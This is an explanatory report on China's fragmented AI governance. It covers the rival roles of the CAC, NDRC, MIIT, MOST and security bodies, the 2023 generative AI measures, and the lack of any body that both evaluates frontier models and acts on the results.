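# AI safety oversight in China: institutional models, competing state bodies and what a new safety institution would need

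## How the Chinese party-state makes AI policy

China has no single agency for artificial intelligence. Several Communist Party and government bodies share responsibility for it, and since 2021 they have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, on synthetic images, audio and video, and on chatbots and other generative systems. Providers of many such services must test them and register with the state before offering them to the public. Most of these rules exist mainly to keep online content within political limits. Oversight of the gravest risks from the most capable models is weaker and more fragmented. No Chinese body both evaluates such models for those risks and has the power to act on the results. Whether China will build an institution that does both, and which part of the bureaucracy would run it, depends a good deal on how the party-state makes policy in general.

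Outsiders can read the published rules and see which agencies signed them and which officials attend international meetings, but the drafting sessions are closed. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, Matt Sheehan warns that parts of his account are informed speculation.

### The layers

Xi Jinping, the 24-member Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee are at the top. The party commissions below them are groups of senior leaders, each setting direction in one policy field, such as cyberspace, science and technology, the economy or foreign affairs. The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, heads the government side, with the ministries under it. Research institutes, testing centres and standards committees are at the bottom and do much of the technical work.

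Almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministerial layer, which here includes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body. (Despite its name, the NDRC is a state agency, not a party commission.) The State Council has issued the big development plans, such as the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. Sheehan writes that the leaders and commissions above the ministries give political direction and approval but usually stay out of the detail of regulatory requirements.

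A party commission outranks a ministry because the Party leads the state and because the people who chair commissions outrank ministers. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission, while the minister of science and technology directs the office that staffs it. The Party describes such bodies as a way to strengthen the "centralized and unified leadership" of its Central Committee over major initiatives, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025). The South China Morning Post's *New rules to set boundaries for China's top decision-making bodies* (2025) interprets the regulations that the Politburo reviewed at that meeting as also meant to restrain commissions and groups, by clarifying their often vague responsibilities so that they do not overstep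 their authority.

One office can have both a party name and a state name. The CAC, for example, is the permanent staff of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. It serves party leaders under the commission's name and publishes regulations for companies under its state name. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang attributes the CAC's unusual standing to this dual role, its direct link to the top leadership and its history, since its predecessor belonged to the Party's propaganda department. Zhang names Xi as the commission's chair, but by Sheehan's later account Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has taken over. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) also has a dual role. It was an ordinary state ministry until 2023, when the Party revived the science commission and placed the commission's office there.

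### Equal rank and joint issue

A ministry takes orders from the bodies above it and gives orders to the institutes below it, but it has no authority over another ministry, because the two hold the same rank. If the CAC wants the police to help enforce a rule on chatbots, it needs the consent of the Ministry of Public Security (MPS).

Agencies that disagree can appeal to leaders who outrank all of them, or they can negotiate a text that each will sign. Appeals are awkward in AI policy because the CAC serves the cyberspace commission and MOST serves the science commission. A dispute between them may have to go above both commissions to reach anyone with authority over both agencies.

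When negotiations end, the bodies involved issue the rule jointly under their names. The lead body signs first, and every other signatory must agree to the text. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the CAC usually drafted the early AI rules itself, often with help from experts at think tanks under other ministries, and brought those ministries in as co-signatories when the draft became final. He sees this as giving the CAC bureaucratic buy-in and greater capacity to enforce the rules.

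Which bodies sign a rule depends on its subject. The CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the MPS and the market regulator signed the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which restricts price discrimination, part of the market regulator's field. The market regulator did not sign the 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar content. MOST signed neither regulation. The CAC can also issue some rules alone, as it did with regulations on security assessments in 2017 and 2018, so another ministry's power to withhold its signature probably matters most when the CAC wants to regulate more than online content.

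### Fragmented authoritarianism

Political scientists call this kind of system "fragmented authoritarianism". Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the model in *Policy Making in China* (1988), and Lieberthal restated it in his introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). In this model, authority below the very peak of the system is "fragmented and disjointed", so much policy emerges from negotiation between agencies rather than command.

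China divides its bureaucracies by both rank and function, so a project often needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which has authority over the others. Lieberthal uses "bargaining" to mean negotiation over resources among units that can effectively veto one another. The economic reforms that began in the late 1970s fragmented authority further. Localities and agencies acquired money outside the central budget and could spend it on their own priorities. Leaders became less likely to purge or demote officials whose proposals lost, so officials argued harder. The new stress on feasibility studies gave each unit a reason to collect evidence for the project it already favoured. Top leaders still had power, but these conditions affected what information reached them and what happened to their decisions afterwards.

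Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, kept the model but added more participants. In his summary, the agencies that carry out a policy get their own interests written into it. He added that journalists, campaigners and officials on the margins of an issue had learned to use the gaps between agencies, chiefly by changing how people described the issue. In a dispute over a dam near the ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan, opponents shifted the theme from developing China's west to protecting cultural heritage, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau a legitimate claim to take part.

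The model was meant to explain only part of the Chinese state. Lieberthal acknowledged that the research behind it came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, one of six clusters into which he sorted the bureaucracy, and that scholars had no systematic access to anyone of ministerial rank or above. Studies of education, personnel and the military in the same volume found much less bargaining, which seemed to require tangible resources to compete for and policies loose enough to leave room in their execution. The model also did not describe the "leading groups", small bodies that connected the top leaders to the bureaucracy and worked largely through personal relationships. AI policy includes areas where bargaining is more likely and areas where it is less likely. The propaganda system directs the control of political content, where the model predicts less bargaining, while computing power,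 data and industrial support are the kinds of resources that economic agencies bargain over.

A more recent objection is that Xi has centralised the system so much that the model no longer holds. FPRI's *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024) describes him as repurposing existing institutions to eliminate fragmentation and local discretion. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Embedded Authoritarianism in the Xi Jinping Era* goes further, arguing that he has fundamentally transformed the old bargaining order. *Beyond Fragmentation*, a companion article from the same institute, confines the claim to foreign policy, where it describes leaders as setting broad goals and leaving state agents to pursue them within unwritten limits.

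Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, tested the objection that fragmentation has ended on military-civil fusion, the drive to join defence and civilian industry. This case should favour the objection, because Xi redefined the policy as a national strategy and in 2017 set up a party commission for it with himself as chair. Lim still could not conclude that fragmentation had ended. The NDRC, the military and the agency that supervises state-owned companies did not appear to share the same goals, and the defence conglomerates had large interests of their own to protect. He suggested keeping the model of fragmented authoritarianism but adding hierarchy to it.

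Xi seems to have set the direction of AI policy, while the bureaucracies worked out most of the content. In 2023, Sheehan found little sign that Xi had managed the AI rules personally. State media had not credited him with directing them, though they often do so in other fields, and the texts lacked the uncompromising approach that usually marks his interventions.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

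The rules for chatbots are the best-documented example. Regulators finished the deep-synthesis regulation on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and officials at the CAC soon judged it inadequate for systems that generate text. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft measures on generative AI under its own name. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Seven bodies issued it, listed in this order: the CAC, the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the MPS and the National Radio and Television Administration.

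Zhang compared the two texts. The main differences were these:

| Subject | CAC draft, April | Joint text, July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No explicit limit to public services | Public-facing services only; research and internal business use fall outside |
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that output and training data are true and accurate | Providers must take appropriate measures |
| Illegal output | Providers must fine-tune the model within three months | No deadline |
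| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Users who break the rules | Provider must suspend or end the service; breaches of social and commercial ethics count | Provider may warn the user or limit functions; only illegal acts count |
| Legal basis | Data and personal information laws | Adds the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which MOST oversees |

The change on accuracy mattered most to developers. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and nobody knew how to prevent this entirely, so providers might have been unable to meet the standard in the April wording. The July wording required diligence instead. It kept most of the political controls. Providers still had to uphold "core socialist values", and services able to influence public opinion still needed a security assessment and an entry in the CAC's algorithm registry before launch.

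Zhang concludes that the July text "appears to be a compromised product after intense negotiations" between the CAC and other authorities, in which the advocates of development gained the upper hand. The new signatories and the changes to the text support her conclusion. The NDRC, MIIT and MOST, which all promote the AI industry, signed the July text but not the draft. The first article gained a reference to a law from MOST's field, and another requires the ministries to manage generative AI within their respective domains. These changes are much like what one would expect from Mertha's account of agencies writing their interests into policy.

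The July text could also have come about through processes other than bargaining between ministries. Sheehan reports that the gap with the United States exposed by ChatGPT led the top leaders to reconsider the balance between control and development, and that they apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy. An instruction from the top could have softened the draft without much bargaining between ministries. Companies and scholars were also publicly pressing for changes, and Chinese regulators sometimes yield to such pressure. Zhang herself gives the example of the E-Commerce Law, whose drafters dropped most of eight provisions on data after technology firms lobbied them. In September 2023 the CAC proposed relaxing its own rules on sending data abroad after businesses complained.

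The signatures and wording are on the public record, but the negotiation is an inference, though a good one, because no public document shows which ministry asked for which change. The strongest evidence of a shift in standing is that the NDRC, which signed none of the earlier AI regulations, has been listed second on key ones since mid-2023.

### Anquan, frontier risk and the AI safety institute

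The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, meaning the prevention of accidents, and security, meaning protection against attack or political harm, so translators have to choose between them. When Xi said in 2018 that China must ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, the word could be translated as "safe" or "secure". The same ambiguity affects the self-assessment that companies submit to the algorithm registry.

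The Chinese word anquan means both "safety" and "security", and in AI policy it covers two agendas, content security and frontier risk. Content security means keeping AI output within China's political and legal limits on speech, and it has been the CAC's main concern for most of the past five years. Frontier risk means severe harm from the most capable models, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a system. In 2025 two bodies under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the computer emergency centre CNCERT, published version 2.0 of an AI Safety and Governance Framework, which devotes significant space to extreme risks, including loss of control. TC260 also has a new working group whose name Sheehan translates as "AI Safety/Security".

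Readers therefore cannot tell from an official reference to an *anquan* assessment whether anyone tested the model for dangerous capabilities or mainly for forbidden speech. The ambiguity is also useful to agencies, because one with a mandate for *anquan* in one sense can probably move into the other without asking for new powers. As at Dujiangyan, how a problem is described helps determine which agencies may take part. CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security deal with a model's hacking ability, while MOST deals with the long-term course of the science. Supporters of lighter regulation can also invoke *anquan*. Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese scholar of AI law, responded to the July 2023 measures by arguing that failure to develop is the greatest *anquan* problem.

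An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced models for serious risks, usually without the power to license them. Britain and the United States have one each, and their work belongs to the frontier-risk side of *anquan*. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. Sheehan does not consider it equivalent to the British or American bodies in design or mandate.

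## What each state body controls

Four bodies have the strongest claims to direct AI policy in China. The CAC writes most of the binding rules. The NDRC plans the economy and has considerable influence over public money, MIIT promotes AI in industry, and MOST plans and funds research. The ministries of public security, state security, foreign affairs and commerce have narrower roles, and the armed forces track the technology through their own system.

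Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 briefing on the AI talks that China and the United States agreed to hold, calls this division "fragmented by design". According to the briefing, Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders since the 2022 party congress instead of putting all of AI under one chain of command. The separate portfolios are well documented, but it is harder to establish whether Xi arranged them to keep any one leader from controlling AI. The portfolios may also change soon, because the Party usually reshuffles its leadership at its congress, and the next one is due in 2027.

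### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The CAC has authority over online information, algorithms, content security and data. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, described how regulation of the online world has expanded in *Better Serving the Nation and Benefiting the People through Governance of the Online Ecosystem* (2026), an article published in December in the party journal *Qiushi*. He wrote that regulators used to deal mainly with information and now also deal with data, algorithms, large models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He also wrote that they used to police mainly content and now also police conduct and the responsible parties. Zhuang has an obvious interest in defining the scope broadly, and his article gives the CAC no legal power.

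China's legislature has strengthened the Cybersecurity Law, which underpins this work. Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed* reports that the revised law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contains the first clause on AI in one of China's basic laws. The clause supports both development and regulation in principle. The larger change is that regulators can now fine a company for a first offence, where previously they could only warn it. The maximum fine is now RMB 10 million for a company and RMB 1 million for the individuals directly responsible.

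The CAC's main tool is control over market entry. Companies must file tests and documents with the CAC before offering a generative AI service to the public, a procedure Asia Society describes as the primary clearance mechanism. None of the other three main competing bodies appears to have a comparable power to block a chatbot's public release.

Two technical bodies do much of the detailed work. TC260 writes the standards that companies use to comply with the rules, and CNCERT handles computer emergencies. CNCERT is closely integrated with the CAC. It runs the CAC's website, and its provincial officials joined a video meeting of the national cyberspace bureaucracy on 5 November 2026 (Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, 2026).

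These two bodies published the AI Safety and Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks. Version 2.0, which added a system for grading the risks, includes the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Sheehan reports that the catalogue now serves as a plan for batches of technical standards, many of them from TC260's new working group on AI *anquan*. The CAC therefore has a way to address frontier risks, even though it built its regulations around online content.

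Cai Qi, who ranks fifth on the Politburo Standing Committee and directs the Party's General Office, is the senior leader above the CAC. Sheehan states that Cai now chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, but no public source confirms this. Asia Society says he holds positions on that commission and the Central National Security Commission, but does not say he chairs either. He was still on the Standing Committee at the end of August 2026, when he opened the Central Party School's new term, according to HK01's *Cai Qi Attends Central Party School Opening Ceremony* (2026).

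Zhuang has run the CAC since 2018 and still held the post on 1 December 2026. He is also director of the commission's office and a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Zhang Yongjun replaced Niu Yibing as one of his deputies in September, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). Asia Society infers from Cai's position that the CAC's warnings about AI threats probably reach the top leadership quickly. This seems plausible, although nobody outside the system has seen what the CAC sends him.

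The CAC still treats political content as a central risk, but it now counts a wider range of harms as risks. Sheehan writes that over roughly the past two years, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have taken up psychological harm, cyberattacks that use AI, and the practical dangers of agents. *Grasping the Trend of Digital and Intelligent Development* (2026), by CAC director Zhuang, names opaque algorithms, defective data, manipulation and autonomous intrusion by agents. In September the CAC also posted on its WeChat account a text by an official surnamed Chen, who asked for closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and both civilian and military uses of AI. According to ABC Color's *China Calls for a "Safety Barrier" for AI* (2026), the risks he listed ranged from false content and data leaks to autonomous weapons. Chen's text is weaker evidence of the CAC's own thinking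 than Zhuang's, since the CAC's connection to it is that it chose to publish it.

The CAC most clearly lacks reach beyond online services. It does not control research budgets or the supply of computing power, and the 2023 measures on generative AI do not cover research or internal business use. Zhuang himself wrote in *Qiushi* that serious problems now often involve several departments, and he asked for standing arrangements to share information, consult and enforce rules jointly. The CAC also had little technical knowledge at first. According to Sheehan, when its officials first met companies about their algorithm filings, the companies had to explain their systems with metaphors and simplified language. That was before 2023, and the work of TC260 and CNCERT suggests that the wider CAC system has learned a good deal since. It still has little experience of discussing technical or regulatory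 questions with foreign officials.

### The National Development and Reform Commission

The NDRC attracts able officials and has considerable power over funding, which is why Sheehan calls it a "super ministry". Part of its AI mandate is public. The State Council has put it in charge of carrying out the AI+ initiative, and it plans national computing infrastructure. The infrastructure work began with "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a programme to build data centres in western China for users in the east, and continues with an integrated national computing network.

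The NDRC's role in coordinating AI policy across the ministries is much less certain. Sheehan says the leadership never made this assignment formal or public, and that he does not know how the coordination works or how well. He has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government, but he could not confirm it.

Asia Society describes an arrangement that may be related, a reported Leading Group on Semiconductor Industry Development with its office at the NDRC. The office is said to have one part for semiconductors, under Xiangli Bin, and another for AI, under Huang Ru, a microelectronics specialist and NDRC vice-chair. Huang's AI office could be the same body as Sheehan's working group, since both accounts have a vice-chair in charge. They could equally be separate bodies, or one of the accounts could be wrong. If the AI office exists as described, its location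 suggests that it focuses more on chips, hardware and computing capacity than on how models behave.

The NDRC's known tools mostly steer investment and open up opportunities. Xinhua's *China to Deepen and Expand the "AI+" Initiative* (2026) sets out its current plans for AI+. The NDRC will organise projects to apply AI to dangerous or exhausting work such as mining, work at height and disaster rescue. It is also building national pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine, where companies in one industry can share computing power, models and data to solve common problems. Its other tools include sector plans and guidelines that classify uses of AI. Asia Society points to a harder power as well, since the NDRC has taken part in cases where AI companies restructured overseas, which gives it some influence over whether capital and technology leave the country.

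The main agency under the NDRC is the National Data Administration, which the government created in 2023 to build a national data market. Large technology companies hold much of the most valuable data and have good commercial reasons not to share it. Early attempts to inventory corporate data reportedly met resistance. The agency's first director came from the CAC, which had led on data until then, and Sheehan suggests the appointment may have been a political compromise. CnAISDA is also reportedly under the NDRC.

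Zheng Shanjie chairs the NDRC. He attended the opening of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in that capacity on 3 November 2026, according to United Daily News' *Li Qiang Proposes AI Governance Initiatives at Wuzhen Summit* (2026). Two more senior leaders have separate ties to the commission:

- Ding Xuexiang has the formal tie. He is the sixth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee and executive vice premier, and his State Council portfolio includes the NDRC.
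- He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member, ranks below Ding, and his tie is largely personal. He spent years at the NDRC as vice-chair and then chair, and Zheng is his protégé. He also runs the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, the party body for economic policy.

Sheehan adds a link to Premier Li Qiang, who outranks Ding and He on the State Council and is vice-chair of the same economic commission. Sheehan says he does not know what effect so many connections have in practice. Several patrons can give an agency more ways to win an argument, but they can also disagree about what it should do. The portfolios of Ding and He are as listed in Asia Society's June 2026 briefing.

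NDRC officials describe AI risk mainly in economic and social terms. At a press conference in November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, began with job losses and promised closer monitoring and a social safety net. He then raised algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data, and addiction to AI systems or emotional dependence on them. IT Home's *NDRC to Strengthen Monitoring of AI Job-Displacement Risks* does not report him mentioning biological weapons or loss of control.

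The commission also addresses broader safety questions. Four months earlier, Wang had spoken of speeding up AI legislation and keeping AI under human control, according to etnet's *NDRC: AI Penetration in Key Industries Passes 80%* (2026). United Daily News' *NDRC: AI Becomes New Engine of Growth* reports that Zheng, visiting the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for stronger AI *anquan* capacity and new models of governance. These remarks are too general to show that the NDRC wants to oversee frontier models itself.

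The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) would be poorly equipped to lead AI safety oversight at present. Asia Society judges that it is not primarily a technical agency and concentrates on data centres and industrial policy rather than the safety of frontier models. No published mandate lets it overrule other ministries on AI. Its influence seems to depend on money, its connections and other agencies' belief that the leadership wants it to coordinate them.

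### The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology

MIIT is responsible for industrial policy, technical standards and communications networks. It claims authority over AI because companies use the technology in factories, equipment and infrastructure. It signs the CAC's main AI regulations as a supporting ministry, but it led the drafting of a 2025 regulation that requires ethics reviews in sensitive fields of science and technology, including AI.

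MIIT's tools include industrial plans, standards, certification and product inspections. Some of these overlap closely with the NDRC's, as a network plan of 26 November 2026 shows. Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026) reports that MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC, named in that order, issued the plan jointly. It covers 6G networks and satellite internet, but also provides for computing clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, the specialised chips that train and run large models, and for a single national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources. The stated aim is to give AI developers more capacity, but such a platform could also give the government useful information about who is training large models. MIIT has also taken enforcement action, recently publishing its first list of smart devices, including watches and cameras, that infringe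 users' rights.

MIIT has several institutes under it with considerable technical knowledge. CAICT, its research and testing institute, employs engineers and policy analysts who have worked closely with the CAC on AI rules. CCID is an affiliated think tank. Industry standards bodies under MIIT also take part in testing, evaluation and certification. These organisations give MIIT a stronger technical base than the NDRC or MOST appears to have, and the CAC partly depends on their staff.

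Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, oversees MIIT. Asia Society's June briefing lists his responsibilities as industry, the spread of information technology and state-owned assets. Through MIIT and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, he has influence over hardware standards and the purchasing rules that affect foreign AI chips in state systems. He ranks below Cai and Ding because he is not on the Standing Committee. Li Lecheng was MIIT's minister in March 2026, when he spoke to reporters during the legislature's annual session. In September the State Council appointed Yu Xiaohui as a vice minister.

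Li's remarks on that occasion were mostly about growth. He said that more than 30 per cent of large industrial enterprises were using AI by the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies had presented over 300 kinds of humanoid robot. *Minister Li Lecheng*, in 24 Chasa, also reports that he called for countries to work out a widely accepted framework of rules for AI. The dangers in the network plan of November 2026 are failures of network security and dependence on foreign suppliers, and the remedies are resilience and self-reliance. MIIT seems to define risk mainly by whether systems work reliably and whether China controls the underlying technology, though this is an inference from a few public statements.

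The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has staff who can test AI models, but it has no clear power to decide what happens after a bad result. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls the filing procedure for public AI services. MIIT would also face a conflict of interest if it had to stop a leading AI product, because it exists partly to promote the industry. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) would have the same conflict.

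### The Ministry of Science and Technology

MOST's authority covers science and technology policy, research funding and the planning of national research projects. A 2023 reorganisation made it the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission and removed peripheral duties such as agricultural research. It now concentrates on strategy, reform of the research system and "chokepoint" technologies, for which China depends on foreign suppliers. Officials there have described it to Sheehan as "the OSTP of China", after the White House office that advises the American president on science. He doubts that the parallel is exact, because MOST is more directly involved in allocating money.

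Funding is the strongest tool of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). The ministry also shapes policy through plans and statements of principle, which bind companies less directly than the regulations of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). MOST probably led the drafting of the 2017 AI development plan and definitely led its implementation. In 2019 an expert committee connected to the ministry published eight principles for AI governance, including respect for privacy and a requirement that AI be *anquan* (safe or secure) and controllable. The committee's 2021 ethical norms added that humans should keep control of AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. Sheehan finds traces of this language in later documents, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

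The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) relies mainly on the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, for expertise on AI governance. The committee drafts principles and does not test models. MOST also works with science and technology committees that the Party has set up in the provinces. According to Asia Society, the Central Science and Technology Commission looks for local policy experiments that work and uses MOST and the provincial committees to extend them elsewhere.

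Ding Xuexiang is above MOST as chair of the science commission and above the NDRC as executive vice premier, so in principle he could settle a dispute between the research planners and the economic planners. He has no equivalent authority over the CAC, where Cai outranks him by one place. Sheehan's guide, written after the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit, names Yin Hejun as the minister of science and technology.

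MOST treats AI risk as a matter of research ethics and scientific direction. In 2021 it drafted a policy on the ethics of science and technology, and in 2022 the central leadership issued a version that named AI, life sciences and medicine as three areas of particular concern. The 2021 norms emphasize human control, which is closer to the problem of losing control of an advanced system than anything in the early content rules. But a committee's ethical norms do not specify which tests a company should run or what result should stop a release.

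MOST lacks the means to make its concerns binding. Sheehan calls its role in domestic regulation largely indirect, and MIIT took the lead on the final rule for ethics reviews even though MOST had championed them. MOST can advise senior leaders through the commission and decide which research receives money. That could matter a good deal for safety research, but it would not let MOST stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

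### Police, intelligence, diplomacy, trade and the armed forces

The Ministry of Public Security handles the law-enforcement side of AI. Its 11th Bureau, the Cybersecurity Protection Bureau, runs the graded protection system, which requires organisations to secure their networks according to each network's importance. The police also investigate cybercrime and protect critical information infrastructure. Asia Society writes that, as AI spreads, they are paying more attention to vulnerabilities in AI systems and the security risks of deploying them. This work overlaps with the CAC's authority over cyberspace, and the two agencies sometimes work on rules together. Mondaq reports that they planned a joint regulation on how large online platforms protect personal information, under which the CAC and other authorities would decide which platforms count as large.

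Less is publicly known about the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service. Sheehan says it takes part in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities, and Asia Society says both the ministry and the police have strong cyber expertise. An intelligence service has reason to study how well a model can find software weaknesses, since it may want to exploit them as well as repair them. It would also have reason to keep the results secret, which could make it poorly suited to host a safety body that has to explain its decisions to companies.

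The Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents Chinese policy to other governments. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates the ministry's work on AI, and the department's head is titled coordinator for AI affairs. Asia Society considers that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the police or the military. The ministry relies heavily on outside experts, notably those at Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, where the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying is honorary dean.

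The Ministry of Commerce has more direct influence over technology than the diplomats do because it administers export controls and other trade measures. It can affect which technologies leave China and how China responds to foreign sanctions. But Asia Society notes that more powerful bodies, such as the NDRC, can step in when a case involves strategic technology, capital or national security.

The armed forces report through a separate chain under the Central Military Commission, which has its own Science and Technology Commission. Since 2018 the science commission has had "rapid response groups" that look for useful commercial inventions and connect them with military users, with visible activity in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. These groups allow the military to follow frontier AI and pass assessments upward without going through a civilian ministry. Purges have disturbed the system's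 leadership. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed Liu Guozhi, who led the science commission from 2016 to 2021, from its list of academicians. According to Asia Society, open records suggest that the local groups have continued to operate. The military has an interest in how capable civilian models become, but no known role in approving them for public use.

### Overlapping claims and the function without an owner

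Asia Society calls the main weakness of this system an "expertise-authority gap". It argues that serious oversight of frontier models would need technical evaluation, national-security authority, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to top leaders, all of which China has but in different institutions. The CAC comes closest to combining them. It has direct access to Cai, can keep services off the market and has a framework that includes extreme risks. However, its mandatory tests grew out of content security, and much of the expertise needed to evaluate advanced models is in MIIT's institutes and in laboratories that cannot block a release.

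Some of the overlaps are probably workable. Two agencies can both plan computing capacity if they sign the same document, as MIIT and the NDRC did in November. A function that no body holds is harder to deal with, because each body can say the problem falls outside its mandate. The table lists the body with the strongest claim to each function and the others that share it. It omits the NDRC's coordinating role because no public document establishes that role.

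| Function | Strongest claim | Others with a part | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write binding rules | CAC | NDRC, MIIT, MOST and MPS as co-signatories; MIIT on ethics reviews; MOFCOM on exports | The CAC needs other signatures once a rule reaches beyond online content |
| Test models | No single body | CAC through required tests, TC260 and CNCERT; MIIT through CAICT; MSS on cyber vulnerabilities | Content, product quality and hacking ability fall to different testers |
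| Fund research | MOST | NDRC; the military for its own needs | Research and industrial projects compete for support |
| Plan industry | NDRC | MIIT; MOST on research | The NDRC and MIIT both plan computing capacity |
| Enforce | CAC for online services | MPS for cybercrime and network security; MIIT for devices; MOFCOM for export controls | The CAC and MPS share network security and personal data |
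| Represent China abroad | MFA | MOST, NDRC, CAC, MIIT and MOFCOM, depending on the subject | The diplomats cannot commit the domestic agencies |
| Evaluate frontier models for severe risks and act on the results | None | CAC has the power over release; MIIT's institutes and state laboratories have much of the expertise | No body has a clear mandate for both |

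## How the lead on AI has shifted, and why agencies compete for it

MOST led on AI policy after 2017, the CAC took over much of that role around 2021, and the NDRC gained a large share of it from 2023. The leadership did not announce these changes by decree. An agency usually gained influence when the leadership wanted what it could provide, and the agency it overtook kept part of the work. Since 2025, MIIT, the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) have also become more prominent.

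The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a detailed account of these changes in 2025. Its researchers link AI policy to how confident China's leaders feel about the country's technology and how well the economy is growing. They argue that leaders tighten control when both are strong and loosen it when both are weak. Carnegie also published Sheehan's 2023 study of the AI rules, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

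### Research first, then control

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. MOST coordinated the work, set up advisory committees and directed resources to basic research and applications. According to Carnegie's researchers, leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of particular uses, such as speech recognition, factory automation and surveillance cameras. AI looked like another technology in which state investment could succeed, as it had in 5G, so a research ministry was an obvious choice to lead. The CAC had a marginal role.

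But MOST did not control most of the policies and funding behind AI. Local governments wrote their own AI strategies and used subsidies to compete for companies, and officials redirected existing government venture capital funds towards AI. Private investors were also enthusiastic, and Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, up from 11 per cent the year before.

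The CAC gained an opening in AI when the use of recommendation algorithms became a problem of content control, which was its field. In April 2018 Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, for circulating inappropriate content. As Zhang recounts, ByteDance blamed its algorithms, which recommended videos by popularity and users' tastes, regardless of quality or truth. The authorities told the company to add human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist values.

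Between 2020 and 2022 the leadership also turned against the large technology companies. Regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. Carnegie's researchers argue that leaders thought the economy and the AI industry were strong enough to withstand this. The economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, and Chinese companies' dominance of the world market for facial recognition persuaded many in the Party that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI.

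The CAC gained most from the crackdown. It expanded from online content into cybersecurity, data and algorithms, and led the regulations on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Some provisions, such as a duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce, but the CAC acquired an algorithm registry and practical experience dealing with AI companies. When chatbots arrived, it could extend an existing procedure to them, while MOST had principles and research programmes.

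The economic cycle does not explain the timing of every rule. The CAC and its partners completed the deep-synthesis regulation in November 2022, although Carnegie puts growth that year at only 3.1 per cent. Regulations take time to write, so an agency can finish one after the conditions that favoured it have passed.

### The two changes of 2023

ChatGPT arrived when China's economy was already in trouble. Property investment was falling, youth unemployment would reach 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and in October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train large models. At first, regulators still reacted as they had during the crackdown. Zhang notes that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. The CAC's strict draft on generative AI followed in April.

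The leadership then appears to have given the NDRC its coordinating role. Carnegie's researchers connect this with a wider effort to check new regulations for their economic effects, especially on business confidence. These checks, officially called "macro-policy orientation consistency evaluations", give an economic planning body grounds to question a rule on any subject, without having to show that it knows the subject better than the agency that drafted the rule.

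The CAC kept the lead on binding rules even as the NDRC rose. It was still the first to sign the July 2023 measures, and it still ran the registry. The NDRC seems to have gained influence over how strict those rules should be, rather than taking over authority for AI.

MOST, by contrast, became the office of the revived science commission that year. Sheehan says this both consolidated and elevated science policy, because responsibility moved from a State Council ministry to a party commission. MOST gained a formal channel to Ding Xuexiang and, through him, to the Standing Committee.

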